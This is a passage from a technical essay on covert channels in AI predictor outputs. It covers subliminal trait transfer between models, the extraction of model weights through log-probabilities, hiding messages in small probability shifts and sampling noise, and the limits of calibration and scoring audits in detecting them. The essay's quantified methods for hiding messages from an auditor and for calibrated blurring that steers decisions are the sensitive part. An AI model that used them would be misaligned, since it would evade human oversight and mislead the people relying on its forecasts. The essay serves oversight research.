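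In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), Li, Ying and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller network. The student reached 75.16% accuracy when it started from the teacher's initial random weights, and 9.52%, about the same as guessing, when it started from different ones.

Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why the starting weights matter. Suppose teacher and student start with identical weights, and training moves the teacher's weights by a small step Δ. Let g be the gradient of one auxiliary output for some noise image, that is, the list of how fast the output changes with each weight. The teacher's output then shifts by about g·Δ, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. To match this shift, training moves the student's weights in the direction g, by an amount proportional to g·Δ. The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's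 is therefore proportional to

(g·Δ) × (g·Δ) = (g·Δ)²,

which is never negative. Unless the overlap is exactly zero, a small enough step makes the student better at whatever the teacher was learning. If the two networks start from different weights, however, their auxiliary outputs already differ for reasons unrelated to digits, and the student's training goes mainly into removing that difference.

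The theorem covers only one small training step, but real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tracked the digit experiment throughout training and found that the pull toward the teacher's skill stayed weak but consistently positive. A countermeasure called liminal training weakened the pull but didn't stop the student from acquiring the skill.

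The shared starting weights serve the same purpose as the code table for the coded 0.703. The auxiliary outputs are useless to a network with different starting weights, unless preparation partly overcomes this. Cloud and colleagues first trained such students to imitate the untrained teacher's auxiliary outputs. With three of these outputs, the students eventually reached about 37% accuracy. A later version of a predictor would not need this preparation if its developers trained it from the same starting weights.

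The number of outputs limits the transfer. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a student in the original experiment passed 50% accuracy with only three auxiliary outputs. Li and colleagues found that accuracy rose steeply as they increased the number of outputs from one towards ten, with most of the gain coming by about five.

### How robust is the effect in language models?

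The evidence is less consistent in language models. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, tested open models and traced the effect to LoRA, a low-compute training method that freezes a model's weights and learns a small correction to them. The preference transferred only when the correction was neither too small nor too large, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights.

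The effect also depended on context. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it was trained and evaluated with the same standard opening instructions, compared with 8.9% for the original model. The rate fell to 12.9% when the evaluation left out those instructions. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable channel. Their objection doesn't apply to the digit experiment, where the effect appears with ordinary training of all the weights.

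Under favourable conditions, the transfer can still be very strong. Li and colleagues raised one model's rate of choosing cats from 3.1% to 91.1% using only number sequences. They also limited the channel by letting students match only a few of the 3,584 numbers in the teacher's internal state. Students that matched two to five numbers still chose cats 50% to 63% of the time, but the rate dropped to about 6% when they matched only one.

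A predictor returns one number at a time, and the closest test of this is a reinforcement learning experiment. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had a student model write lists of invented words or of numbers. A judge model with a favourite animal scored each list by the probability it assigned to the text, and the student learned only from its own lists and these scores. Kim and Choi compared this student with one whose judge preferred a different animal.

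In 17 of 48 settings, the student's preferences shifted detectably toward its judge's animal. In the tests with numbers, the judge's animal slightly affected how strongly it favoured large numbers over small ones, and the student learned from this difference. When Kim and Choi removed only the part of the scores that differed between the two judges, the transfer disappeared. They detected no transfer with judges from another model family, which again suggests that the reader needs to resemble the source.

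The shifts were small. A typical shift changed the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%, and in several of the 17 settings the animal students named when asked did not measurably change. However, Kim and Choi report that undesirable traits did appear in students' answers when the judges favoured rude, harsh or persuasive text.

A judge that only marks which of two texts is better gives a 1-bit answer. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) tests a setup where one copy of a language model judges number sequences from another copy and passes on only its preferences. Kim and Choi report that such preference labels carry a judge's traits to a student.

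### Log-probabilities in commercial services

The outputs of a commercial model can also reveal how it is built. In 2024, several providers let users see the log probabilities of a model's most likely next tokens, and raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used these features to recover the entire final layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20.

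The attack works because a model computes its tens of thousands of token probabilities from a much shorter list of internal numbers. The probabilities can therefore vary in far fewer ways than their number suggests. With enough probabilities, an outsider can work out how long the internal list is and, up to some unavoidable ambiguity, how the final layer converts it into probabilities. As in the attacks on competition scores, the questioner deduced this information from accurate answers.

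Carlini and colleagues told the affected providers before publishing. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. The remedies Carlini and colleagues proposed included barring users from adjusting scores and viewing log-probabilities in the same request, adding noise, and limiting the number of requests. By 2026, Merdjanovska and colleagues were listing OpenAI, Claude and Amazon's Bedrock among the services that return no log-probabilities.

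Hiding the probabilities doesn't stop the leak if users can still adjust the scores. Carlini and colleagues showed that a user can measure the gap between two tokens' scores by changing the adjustment until the model chooses a different token. Each reply contains only the model's choice, and the attack needs more queries, but together the replies reveal the hidden scores to as many as 18 bits of precision.

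## How much accuracy does a hidden message cost, and would calibration checks notice?

To hide a message in a probability, a sender has to shift it away from the honest value, which worsens the average score under a strictly proper scoring rule. But the penalty grows with the square of the shift, so small shifts barely affect the score.

### The cost of a small shift

Suppose an event has true probability p and the predictor reports p + δ. The Brier score is (1 − p − δ)² if the event happens and (p + δ)² if it doesn't. Weighting these by their probabilities gives an expected score of

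p(1 − p − δ)² + (1 − p)(p + δ)² = p(1 − p) + δ².

A forecast that reports the true probability p has an expected score of p(1 − p). Shifting the forecast by δ worsens that score by exactly δ², whatever p is. Reporting 0.71 when the true probability is 0.70 raises the expected score from 0.21 to 0.2101.

Log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, behaves in a similar way. The same shift raises it on average by

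p ln(p/(p + δ)) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p − δ)) ≈ δ²/(2p(1 − p)) nats.

A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms and equals 1.44 bits. The expression on the left is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) shows that each proper scoring rule has its own divergence, which for the Brier score is the squared distance.

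The effect on decisions explains the square. If the hospital reserves beds when the forecast passes some threshold, a shift changes the decision only if the threshold lies between the honest number and the reported one. The honest number was then already close to the threshold, so the wrong decision does little harm. If thresholds vary widely among users, the chance of a changed decision and the average loss from it are both proportional to δ, so the overall loss is proportional to δ². The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while log-loss gives more weight to those near 0 and 1.

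A sender who knows a user's decision threshold can do more damage by shifting a forecast across it. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) proves that under any bounded proper scoring rule, including one built from a single threshold, a shift of δ increases the expected loss by at most a constant times δ. A shift of 0.01 could therefore make a user lose up to about 1% of what is at stake in that decision, compared with a loss of 0.0001 on the Brier score.

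A sender could encode a message by moving an honest answer of 0.70 up or down by at most 0.01, in steps of 0.001. This gives 21 possible reports, from 0.690 to 0.710, so each answer can carry 4.39 bits. If the sender uses all 21 equally often, the average squared shift is 3.67 × 10⁻⁵. The expected Brier score rises from 0.21 to 0.2100367, and the expected log-loss rises by about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ bits. If the honest answer were 0.05, the same shifts would raise the expected Brier score by the same amount but would raise the expected log-loss by about 4.5 times as much.

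These figures assume that the honest answer equals the true probability. If the honest answer is off by e, shifting it by δ changes the accuracy loss from e² to (e + δ)², a difference of 2eδ + δ². If the message is unrelated to the predictor's errors, the 2eδ term averages out and the message still adds δ². Honest errors are likely to reduce accuracy far more. A typical error of 0.05 adds 0.0025 to the loss, 68 times as much as the message does.

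### How many outcomes would an auditor need?

Imagine an auditor with an ideal reference, a second predictor that always gives the honest answer. The auditor waits for the outcomes and scores both predictors on the same questions. Let X be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The difference between the two Brier scores on one question is

(p + δ − X)² − (p − X)² = δ² + 2δ(p − X).

The first term is the accuracy lost by sending the message. The second is luck, which averages zero but is usually much larger than the first. If the sender reports 0.71 instead of 0.70, the first term is 0.0001. The second is −0.006 if the patient returns and 0.014 if not, so the altered forecast scores better than the honest one 70% of the time.

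MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, works out how long skill takes to outweigh luck in forecasting tournaments. The variance of the difference on one question is about 4p(1 − p)δ². Over N questions, the average difference therefore has a standard deviation of √(4p(1 − p)E[δ²]/N), where E[δ²] is the mean squared shift. For the expected gap to be z standard deviations wide, the auditor needs

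N = 4z²p(1 − p)/E[δ²]

resolved questions. With z = 2 and the 21-value message, N is 4 × 4 × 0.21 / (3.67 × 10⁻⁵), or about 92,000. Even then, an auditor who raises the alarm at two standard deviations will miss the message about half the time, because luck is as likely to shrink the gap as to widen it. Catching it 95% of the time takes about 300,000 questions.

In this example, switching to log-loss wouldn't reduce the number of questions the auditor needs, because it would increase the gap and the noise by the same factor.

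| Largest shift, in steps of 0.001 | Bits per answer | Mean squared shift | Log-loss cost (bits) | Questions needed at z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.001 | 1.58 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 million |
| ±0.005 | 3.46 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 336,000 |
| ±0.010 | 4.39 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 92,000 |
| ±0.050 | 6.66 | 8.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.9 × 10⁻³ | 4,000 |

Doubling the range adds about one bit but quadruples the loss of accuracy, so a cautious sender would rather use more decimals than wider shifts. A sender who can use every 32-bit float from 0.695 to 0.705 gets 17.4 bits per answer with a mean squared shift of 8.3 × 10⁻⁶, less than a quarter of the shift for the 4.39-bit message. Rounding is an obvious remedy because the number of bits depends on how many values can be distinguished, while the loss of accuracy depends on the width of the range.

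The accuracy lost to these messages is small compared with the effect of ordinary luck. In 2010, MacKay won a prediction tournament covering 64 World Cup matches with an average Brier score 0.002 better than the runner-up's. That margin is about 55 times the accuracy lost to the 21-value message, yet MacKay concluded that luck had probably decided the result.

The ideal reference is a simplification. An auditor who had the exact honest number for each question could spot the change immediately by comparing 0.703 with 0.700, without needing any outcomes. The calculation still shows how little information the scores contain, even in a comparison designed to cancel most of the luck. Without a reference, an auditor who knew that the average score should be 0.21 would need about 100 million questions to detect the rise. With an imperfect reference whose typical error is 0.05, the doctored predictor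 would usually score better than the reference. If honest answers already vary at random, a sender may be able to use that randomness to send a message without leaving a statistical trace.

### Why calibration barely changes

A calibration check compares forecasts with outcomes, and small shifts hardly affect this comparison. Suppose the honest answers vary from patient to patient with a variance of 0.05, and the shifts are independent of them. When a predictor is calibrated, plotting outcomes against forecasts gives a line with a slope of 1, so patients with forecasts 0.10 higher return 10 percentage points more often. Random shifts flatten the line slightly, because some of the highest reports are high only because of the shift. The slope becomes

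Var(p)/(Var(p) + Var(δ)) = 0.05/(0.05 + 0.0000367) = 0.9993.

If the average patient has a 0.5 chance of returning, patients with a reported probability of 0.700 will return about 69.985% of the time. An auditor would need about 39 million patients with that forecast for the gap of 0.015 percentage points to be twice the standard error.

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, explain where the rest of the cost goes. They sort all the questions into bins, with one bin for each forecast value. The calibration score is the average squared gap between a bin's forecast and how often its events happen. The refinement score is the average variance of the outcomes within a bin, which is low when the forecaster has separated likely events from unlikely ones. The Brier score is the sum of the two:

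Brier score = calibration score + refinement score.

In the hospital example, the message adds 3.67 × 10⁻⁵ to the Brier score. If outcomes follow the straight line above, less than a thousandth of this increase (about 2.7 × 10⁻⁸) appears in the calibration score. The rest appears in the refinement score, because each bin now contains patients with slightly different risks. A sender could remove the calibration error too by moving every report 0.07% closer to the average.

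The split is different if honest answers take only a few values. If every patient had a true probability of exactly 0.70, the whole loss of accuracy would appear in the calibration score, because patients given a forecast of 0.710 would return only 70% of the time. The auditor would need about 8,400 outcomes at that value to detect this gap at two standard errors. But many calibration checks group nearby forecasts, and in a group such as 0.65 to 0.75 the upward and downward shifts would cancel out.

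Foster and Hart argue that evaluators should test expertise with the Brier score rather than calibration alone, because calibrated forecasts can be uninformative. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who correctly alternates between 100% and 0% has a calibration score of essentially zero, and so does one who says 50% every day. But the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has 0.25. Foster and Hart's *Proper Calibeating* shows that every proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, splits into calibration and refinement.

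### Forecasts that are blurred on purpose

The forecaster who says 50% every day might know nothing about the pattern, or might know it and withhold it. In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, Jain and Perchet (2026) study how much a knowledgeable forecaster can withhold. In their model, a decision-maker compares past forecasts with outcomes and trusts new forecasts as long as the past ones look calibrated. The forecaster knows the true probabilities but also cares about what the decision-maker does, and faces a heavy penalty for failing the calibration test.

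Jain and Perchet prove that calibration limits the forecaster to mean-preserving contractions of the truthful forecasts. A mean-preserving contraction merges some higher and lower values into values in between while keeping the average the same. The forecaster can therefore make the forecasts less informative, but not more extreme than the evidence supports. The proof assumes that the events follow stable long-run statistics.

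Their main example is a place where each day has an 80% chance of having the same weather as the day before. The honest forecast of rain is 80% after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one, and rainy and dry days are equally common in the long run. The forecaster can replace these with less informative forecasts of 60% and 40% as follows.

| Yesterday | Honest forecast | How often the forecaster reports 60% | How often the forecaster reports 40% |
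|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 80% | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Dry | 20% | 1/3 | 2/3 |

On days when the forecaster reports 60%, the true chance of rain is 80% two times in three and 20% one time in three, so it rains on 2/3 × 80% + 1/3 × 20% = 60% of these days, as forecast. By symmetry, it rains on 40% of the other days. In a ten-day illustration by Jain and Perchet, both the honest and the blurred forecasts pass the calibration test, while a third forecaster, who exaggerates to 100% and 0%, fails.

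The blurred forecasts have a worse Brier score, 0.24 instead of 0.16, and all of the increase is in refinement. The forecaster's choice between 60% and 40% can also carry a message. A reader who knows yesterday's weather, and therefore the honest forecast, could extract up to 0.92 bits from each report. But this adds 0.08 to the Brier score, about 2,200 times as much as hiding 4.39 bits in the last digits of 0.70, so small shifts are a far more efficient way to send secrets.

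Blurring is more useful for influencing decisions. Suppose half the hospital's patients have a 0.80 chance of returning, the other half have a 0.60 chance, and the hospital reserves a bed for anyone at 0.70 or above. With honest predictions, half the patients would get beds. If the predictor reports 0.70 for everyone, every patient gets a bed, and the predictor is still perfectly calibrated because 70% of them return. This requires no code table, and the hospital has no reason to doubt the number.

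Jain and Perchet apply their result to a financial platform that benefits when users spend more time on it. Precise forecasts improve its reputation, but vague ones make users stay longer to look for more information. The true chance that the market is in its good state is either 5% or 95%. For some weighting of these two motives, the platform does best by reporting 15% or 85% instead. When the true chance is 95%, it reports 85% eight times in nine and 15% one time in nine. When the true chance is 5%, it does the reverse. This keeps the forecasts calibrated.

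The paper also shows that the forecaster's best long-run payoff equals that in Bayesian persuasion, a model where the forecaster commits in advance to a rule for what to reveal and the decision-maker knows the rule. Passing a calibration test lets the forecaster achieve the same payoff without that commitment.

An auditor with honest answers for comparison could detect the hospital's blurred forecasts at two standard deviations after about 320 patients, because blurring worsens the Brier score by 0.01. Without such a reference, the blurred predictor looks like an honest but less skilled one. Nobody knows the best achievable refinement score, so a mediocre score doesn't prove that the predictor is withholding information.

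A second forecaster can help even if nobody trusts it. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) describes a cross-calibration test by Feinberg and Stewart, which groups days by the combination of forecasts given and checks each forecaster within each group. In the rain example, suppose a rival reports the honest 80% and 20%. On days when the blurred forecast is 60% and the rival's is 80%, it rains 80% of the time, so the blurred forecast fails. Feinberg and Stewart proved that a forecaster who reports the true probabilities is certain to pass in the long run, whatever the others do. But the test requires a rival with the information the first forecaster is concealing, and grouping days by several forecasts leaves fewer outcomes for each check.

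### Passing without any knowledge

A forecaster can pass a calibration test without knowing anything about the events. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) shows that a forecaster can get arbitrarily close to perfect calibration on any sequence of events by randomizing its forecasts. The randomness is necessary because any fixed rule fails on some sequence, such as one where it rains whenever the forecast chance of rain is below 50% and is sunny otherwise.

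One way to do this is to keep a record of how often it has rained after each possible forecast. A forecast of 0% can never have been too high, and a forecast of 100% can never have been too low, so somewhere in that range there must be either a value with no error so far or two neighbouring values, one too low and one too high. The forecaster uses the value with no error if there is one. Otherwise, it picks randomly between the two neighbours, with odds that depend on the size of their past errors. Whether it rains or not, the errors then tend to cancel out over time.

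Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, call a test manipulable if someone with no knowledge can choose forecasts at random and be likely to pass, whatever the outcomes. Earlier work had shown that a test is manipulable, whether or not it measures calibration, if it uses only the outcomes and the forecasts made along the way and is unlikely to fail a forecaster who knows the true probabilities.

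Their solution requires the forecaster to hand over a complete theory before any events occur, not just a record of forecasts. The theory must give a probability for the next event after every possible history. The tester has a list of outcome sequences that comes arbitrarily close to every possible sequence. Around each sequence on the list, the tester marks a small group of similar sequences to which the theory gives a very low total probability. The test rejects the theory if the actual sequence of outcomes falls into one of these groups however small the tester makes them.

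The true theory has zero probability of failing, because the tester can make the combined probability of the groups as small as they like. But for any method of choosing theories at random, there are many sequences on which the chosen theory is certain to fail. A predictor with fixed weights and no memory could in principle supply a theory to test, because an auditor can ask it about histories that never happened.

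This guarantee is only that an ignorant forecaster fails on some sequences, which may be unlikely to occur. Olszewski and Sandroni note that if the tester has a finite list of processes that might generate the data, a forecaster with no other knowledge can still choose a theory at random that will probably pass, whichever of them does. The basic version of the test also needs an infinite sequence of outcomes, but they adapt it to finite data.

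A non-manipulable test can rely on forecasts and outcomes alone if the possible processes are restricted. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) constructs such a test for exchangeable processes, in which the order of the outcomes doesn't affect their probability. This might suit a series of similar patients but not weather in which one day affects the next.

All these tests are meant to separate forecasters who know the probabilities from those who don't. A sender who reports 0.703 knows them and makes forecasts that are almost exactly right, so even a perfect test of knowledge wouldn't show whether the last digit carries a message.

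### Calibration measures that don't reward dishonesty

Standard calibration measures can also encourage forecasters to give less precise answers. The most common measure, expected calibration error (ECE), is the average absolute gap between each forecast value and the observed frequency of the events given that value. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which people's true probabilities all differ and lie between 1/3 and 2/3. If a predictor reports these probabilities, each value occurs only once, so its observed frequency is either 0 or 1 and the ECE is at least 1/3. If the predictor instead says 0.5 for everyone, its ECE shrinks towards zero as the number of people grows.

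*Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the constant forecast still scores best under the usual remedy of grouping nearby forecasts into bins. Hartline and colleagues prove more generally that, under all the calibration measures known before theirs, replacing every forecast with the average forecast never increases the error, whatever the outcomes. Developers who choose between predictors by these measures may therefore favour the ones that reveal less.

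A calibration measure is truthful if reporting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected error. Hartline and colleagues designed one that works when the predictor makes all its forecasts before seeing any outcomes. For each cut-off between 0 and 1, it splits the forecasts into those below and those above. In each group, it adds up the differences between forecasts and outcomes and squares the total. It then adds the two squares, divides by the square of the number of forecasts, and averages the results over all cut-offs. The expected result is the sum of two parts. One depends on how far the forecasts are from the true probabilities and is zero when the forecasts are honest. The other comes from chance in the outcomes and is the same whatever the predictor reports.

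This removes the incentive to blur but adds only a small penalty for blurring. For T randomly chosen patients from the hospital example, half with a 0.80 chance of returning and half with 0.60, the expected error is 0.20/T for honest forecasts and 0.21/T when the predictor reports 0.70 for everyone. Both errors must approach zero as T grows, because a sound basic requirement for a calibration measure is that any calibrated predictor's error should vanish with enough data, and the blurred predictor is calibrated.

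The measure is no better than the Brier score at detecting small shifts. In a fixed group of n answers with a true probability of 0.70, chance alone contributes 0.21n to the expected squared total, and the 21-value message adds 0.0000367n. This is an increase of about 0.017%, the same as for the Brier score.

Truthful measures do give more consistent rankings. Lu and colleagues prove that these measures never give a more informative calibrated predictor a larger expected error than a less informative one. In their tests on image classifiers, reducing the number of bins from 2,000 to 5 reversed the relationship between a standard calibration error and prediction quality. The relationship was much more stable with the truthful measures.

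Truthfulness is harder to achieve when the predictor sees each outcome before making the next forecast, because it can use later forecasts to repair its record. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sequence of fair coin flips, then certain zeros, then certain ones. Suppose each part has 100 rounds and the coin gives 55 ones. An honest predictor says 0.5 for the flips, 0 for the certain zeros and 1 for the certain ones, which gives an ECE of 0.017. A dishonest predictor does the same, except that it says 0.5 for ten of the certain zeros. Exactly 55 of the 110 rounds in which it said 0.5 were ones, so its ECE is zero.

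*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) found large incentives of this kind in most existing measures and proposed one that was approximately truthful. Gokul and colleagues prove that no measure for sequential forecasts can be exactly truthful while also reliably separating calibrated from miscalibrated predictors, because even an honest predictor will occasionally look badly miscalibrated by chance and can then gain by making dishonest forecasts that repair its record.

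However, the remaining incentive to lie can be extremely small. Gokul and colleagues construct measures under which the possible gain from lying shrinks almost exponentially with the number of forecasts. They take an existing calibration measure, subtract an allowance for sampling error, and add a small multiple of the Brier score to penalise dishonest answers. Shifting a forecast by δ still adds only δ² to the Brier part, and the weight on that part shrinks as the number of forecasts grows.

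## Can a hidden message leave no trace at all?

A hidden message can leave no statistical trace if the honest answers are partly random and the sender imitates that randomness exactly. An auditor who compares scores will eventually notice a message that makes the answers less accurate, although this may take hundreds of thousands of outcomes. If the message leaves the overall pattern of answers unchanged, collecting more answers doesn't help the auditor detect it.

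Researchers often illustrate the problem with a prison story that Simmons introduced in 1983 and Hopper, Langford and von Ahn retell in *Provably Secure Steganography* (2002). Two inmates plan an escape, but they can communicate only through a channel that a warden monitors. If the warden finds any code, both go into solitary confinement. Encryption alone doesn't help, because an unreadable message would show that they were using a code. When the channel is a predictor's answers, the inmates correspond to the sender and the reader, and the warden corresponds to an auditor who sees every answer.

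### Identical distributions

Cachin proposed the strictest standard for this kind of hiding in 1998. As Ryabko and Ryabko explain in *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008), Cachin calls a system perfectly secure if its outputs have the same probability distribution with a hidden message as without one. If P is the distribution of honest answers and Q is the distribution of answers that carry messages, their relative entropy is

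D = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers x. This is another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it is zero only when P and Q are identical. Any rule for raising the alarm then goes off equally often whether or not there is a message, so the auditor can do no better than guess. This applies only to tests on the answers themselves. Someone might still find the sender by examining the predictor's weights.

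Suppose the hospital's predictor reports probabilities to two decimals, and an honest predictor with an estimate of 0.705 tosses a fair coin to choose between 0.70 and 0.71. A sender could instead report 0.71 for a secret 1 and 0.70 for a secret 0. If the secret bits are as random as coin tosses, the sender's answers have exactly the same distribution as the honest predictor's.

The coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, so the hidden message can't exceed 1 bit per answer. *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (Harmsen and Pearlman, 2008) shows that, in general, a sender with perfect security can hide no more bits in each output than the entropy of the honest output, because the altered outputs must have that same entropy.

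A single answer may hold less than this limit. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) shows that every perfectly secure encoding corresponds to a coupling, which is a joint distribution of messages and answers that leaves the probabilities of each unchanged. The mutual information between message M and answer S is

I(M; S) = H(M) + H(S) − H(M, S).

The first two terms are fixed, so the best encoding is the coupling with the lowest joint entropy. Suppose the honest predictor outputs 0.70 three-quarters of the time and 0.71 the rest, and the message is one random bit. The best encoding sends 0.70 for every 0 and splits the 1s evenly between 0.70 and 0.71. The joint entropy is then 1.5 bits, so the answer conveys 1 + 0.81 − 1.5 = 0.31 bits. Spreading a longer message over many answers can bring the average close to 0.81 bits per answer.

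### A shared secret

Security researchers usually assume that the auditor knows the hiding method and lacks only the key. An auditor who knew that 0.71 stood for 1 could decode the hospital's answers as easily as the reader, and would notice if they spelled out a sentence. The sender therefore has to encrypt the message first, so that the decoded bits look like noise to anyone without the key. A one-time pad, a random string of bits as long as the message, does this perfectly. The sender combines the pad with the message, and the reader removes it.

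Ryabko and Ryabko stress that the key only encrypts the message. Once the message looks like noise, hiding it requires no other secret. But the reader still has to know something that the auditor doesn't. According to *Public-Key Steganography*, strangers with no shared secret can exchange undetectable messages under standard cryptographic assumptions if the auditor's computing power is limited, but not if it is unlimited.

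*Computationally Efficient Covert Communication* (Zhang, Bakshi and Jaggi, 2016) describes an exception in which the sender and reader need no shared secret because the auditor sees a noisier signal than the reader does. This might apply to a predictor if its logs kept probabilities to two decimals while the user received three.

An engineer who tampers with a predictor can plant a key in it. A sender that emerged during training would need to share some other secret with the reader, such as weights.

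### Security against limited auditors

A sender doesn't need perfect security in practice, because no auditor has unlimited computing power. Hopper and colleagues define a weaker, computational standard through a game. The auditor can first draw as many honest outputs as they like. They then submit messages of their choice to a source that either hides the messages in its outputs or ignores them and returns honest outputs, and they have to guess which. The auditor's advantage is the difference between how often they guess "hidden message" in the two cases. The system is secure if no auditor with a realistic amount of computing time can get more than a negligible advantage.

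Hopper and colleagues prove that secure systems of this kind exist if one-way functions do. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography relies on them. A short key is then enough, because the sender can stretch it into a long sequence that no auditor with realistic computing power can distinguish from noise.

The honest outputs still have to be random, and the proof requires that every possible output block always has a probability below one half. The sender must also be able to draw honest samples. In the journal version, Hopper, von Ahn and Langford prove that any such system needs this ability. A human letter writer might struggle to produce several independent versions of the same letter, which the original paper acknowledges as a weak point. A computer program can be much easier to sample than a person.

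### Fixed and random answers from a predictor

If an honest predictor always gives the same answer to the same question, that answer has zero entropy, so a sender cannot hide a message in it undetectably.

In the Scientist AI design by Bengio and colleagues, the correct probability is fixed, but the system's estimate of it can involve chance. The system can use an Explainer, a second trained model that generates statements relevant to the question. Considering every possible statement would take too much computing, so the system can sample several small sets, have the predictor evaluate each statement, and average the resulting probabilities. Unless the software fixes the random numbers, asking the same question again will give a slightly different average.

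The standard error measures how much such an average typically varies. When the variation follows a bell curve, its entropy is about

½ log₂(2πe s²) bits,

where s is the standard error in units of the last reported decimal. If the standard error is 0.01 and the system reports three decimals, s is 10 and the entropy is 5.4 bits. The most likely value has a probability of only about 4%, far below the limit of one half in the proof by Hopper and colleagues.

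The entropy falls as the system averages more samples. The table assumes that estimates from single samples have a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Samples averaged | Standard error | Entropy at three decimals |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.02 | 6.4 bits |
| 100 | 0.01 | 5.4 bits |
| 400 | 0.005 | 4.4 bits |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 2.0 bits |

Removing each extra bit requires four times as many samples. A sender who replaces the sampling noise with a message is also no less accurate than the honest system, which was already making errors of this size.

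Whether a sender can use this room depends on who controls the random draws. If trusted code adds the noise, a sender in the network can only add shifts on top of it, which makes the answers more spread out. Harmsen and Pearlman analyse a similar case where the auditor raises the alarm if the variance of the signal exceeds a threshold c. If the noise alone has variance σ², the sender can hide at most ½ log₂(c/σ²) bits per output. This limit is 0.14 bits if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the alarm is set at a standard deviation of 0.011. It is zero if the alarm is set at the noise level.

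A sender that influences the Explainer's choices can hide a message more easily, because those choices produce the noise. But an auditor could ask the same question a thousand times and check how much the answers vary. A sender with no memory of earlier queries and no fresh random numbers would give the same answer every time, while honest answers would vary.

Hardware can have a similar effect. Computers round after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Chips that do many calculations in parallel don't always use the same order. If this moves an answer near 0.70 by about one millionth, the variation has an entropy of about 6 bits in a 32-bit float, where neighbouring values are about 0.00000006 apart. Rounding the answer to three decimals almost always removes it. As with noise from trusted code, a sender could use the full 6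 bits only by controlling the variation.

### The square-root law

A sender who can't match the honest distribution exactly will eventually leave a trace. *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), a review of the field, explains that under the square-root law, such a sender can stay hidden only by keeping the total message length roughly proportional to √n, where n is the number of outputs. With a hundred times as many answers, the sender can hide only ten times as many bits, so the number of hidden bits per answer falls towards zero as n grows.

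This is because the random variation in a count grows with √n. Suppose half of all honest answers end in an odd digit. Among 10,000 answers, the auditor expects 5,000 odd ones, give or take about 50. Among a million, the count varies by about 500. If a sender added a few dozen odd digits to the first batch, or a few hundred to the second, the excess could pass for chance. But altering a constant 1% of answers in one direction would shift the second count by thousands.

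Soltani, Goeckel and colleagues (2018), in *Fundamental Limits of Covert Bit Insertion in Packets*, prove the law for internet traffic. In their model, a sender adds secret bits to the unused space in passing data packets, and a reader further along removes them. An auditor between the two sees the packets' sizes but not their contents. The auditor knows the usual distribution of sizes and how the hiding method works, but doesn't have the key the reader uses to identify which packets to check.

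If the sender alters a small share p of the packets, the relative entropy per packet is proportional to p². Over n packets it adds up to a multiple of np². Soltani and colleagues use a standard bound on the auditor's chance of error:

chance of error ≥ ½ − √(D/2),

where D is the total relative entropy in nats and a message is as likely as not. To keep D constant as traffic grows, the sender has to make p proportional to 1/√n. The number of altered packets, np, then grows as √n.

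No method can beat this growth rate in their model, because the auditor can compare the average packet size with its expected value. Chance variation in the average shrinks as 1/√n, so if the number of added bits grows faster than √n, the average eventually becomes noticeably too large.

The same calculation works for a predictor. Suppose honest answers are spread evenly over 32 neighbouring values, but a sender misjudges their centre and uses only the upper 16. Each altered answer then carries 4 bits. The next table shows how much this sender can hide while the auditor guesses correctly at most 55% of the time.

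| Answers given | Answers altered | Hidden bits | Hidden bits per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7 | 28 | 0.0028 |
| 1,000,000 | 71 | 283 | 0.00028 |
| 100,000,000 | 707 | 2,828 | 0.000028 |

The bound is conservative, so this sender could hide a few times more, but the growth rate would be the same. Experiments also support the law. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) reports tests of three ways to hide data in digital images against four detection methods, and the results closely followed a square root.

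### When the hidden rate stays constant

The law doesn't apply to every imperfect channel. ZivariFard, Wang and Ashikhmin (2026), in *From Classical to Quantum Channels*, study when a sender can send at a constant rate without detection. In their model, a sender with no message always transmits the same innocent input, and noise turns each input into a random output. A constant rate is possible if some mixture of the other inputs gives the auditor the same distribution of outputs as the innocent input, and the reader can tell those inputs apart to some extent.

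For example, suppose an honest predictor randomly answers yes to a certain kind of question 70% of the time. A sender can instead make it say yes with probability 50% or 90%. Using each setting half the time produces 70% yes answers overall, so the auditor sees nothing unusual. A reader who sees the same answers can learn up to 0.15 bits from each, or nearly 1,500 bits over 10,000 answers. A sender who could choose every answer could send 0.88 bits per answer, the full entropy.

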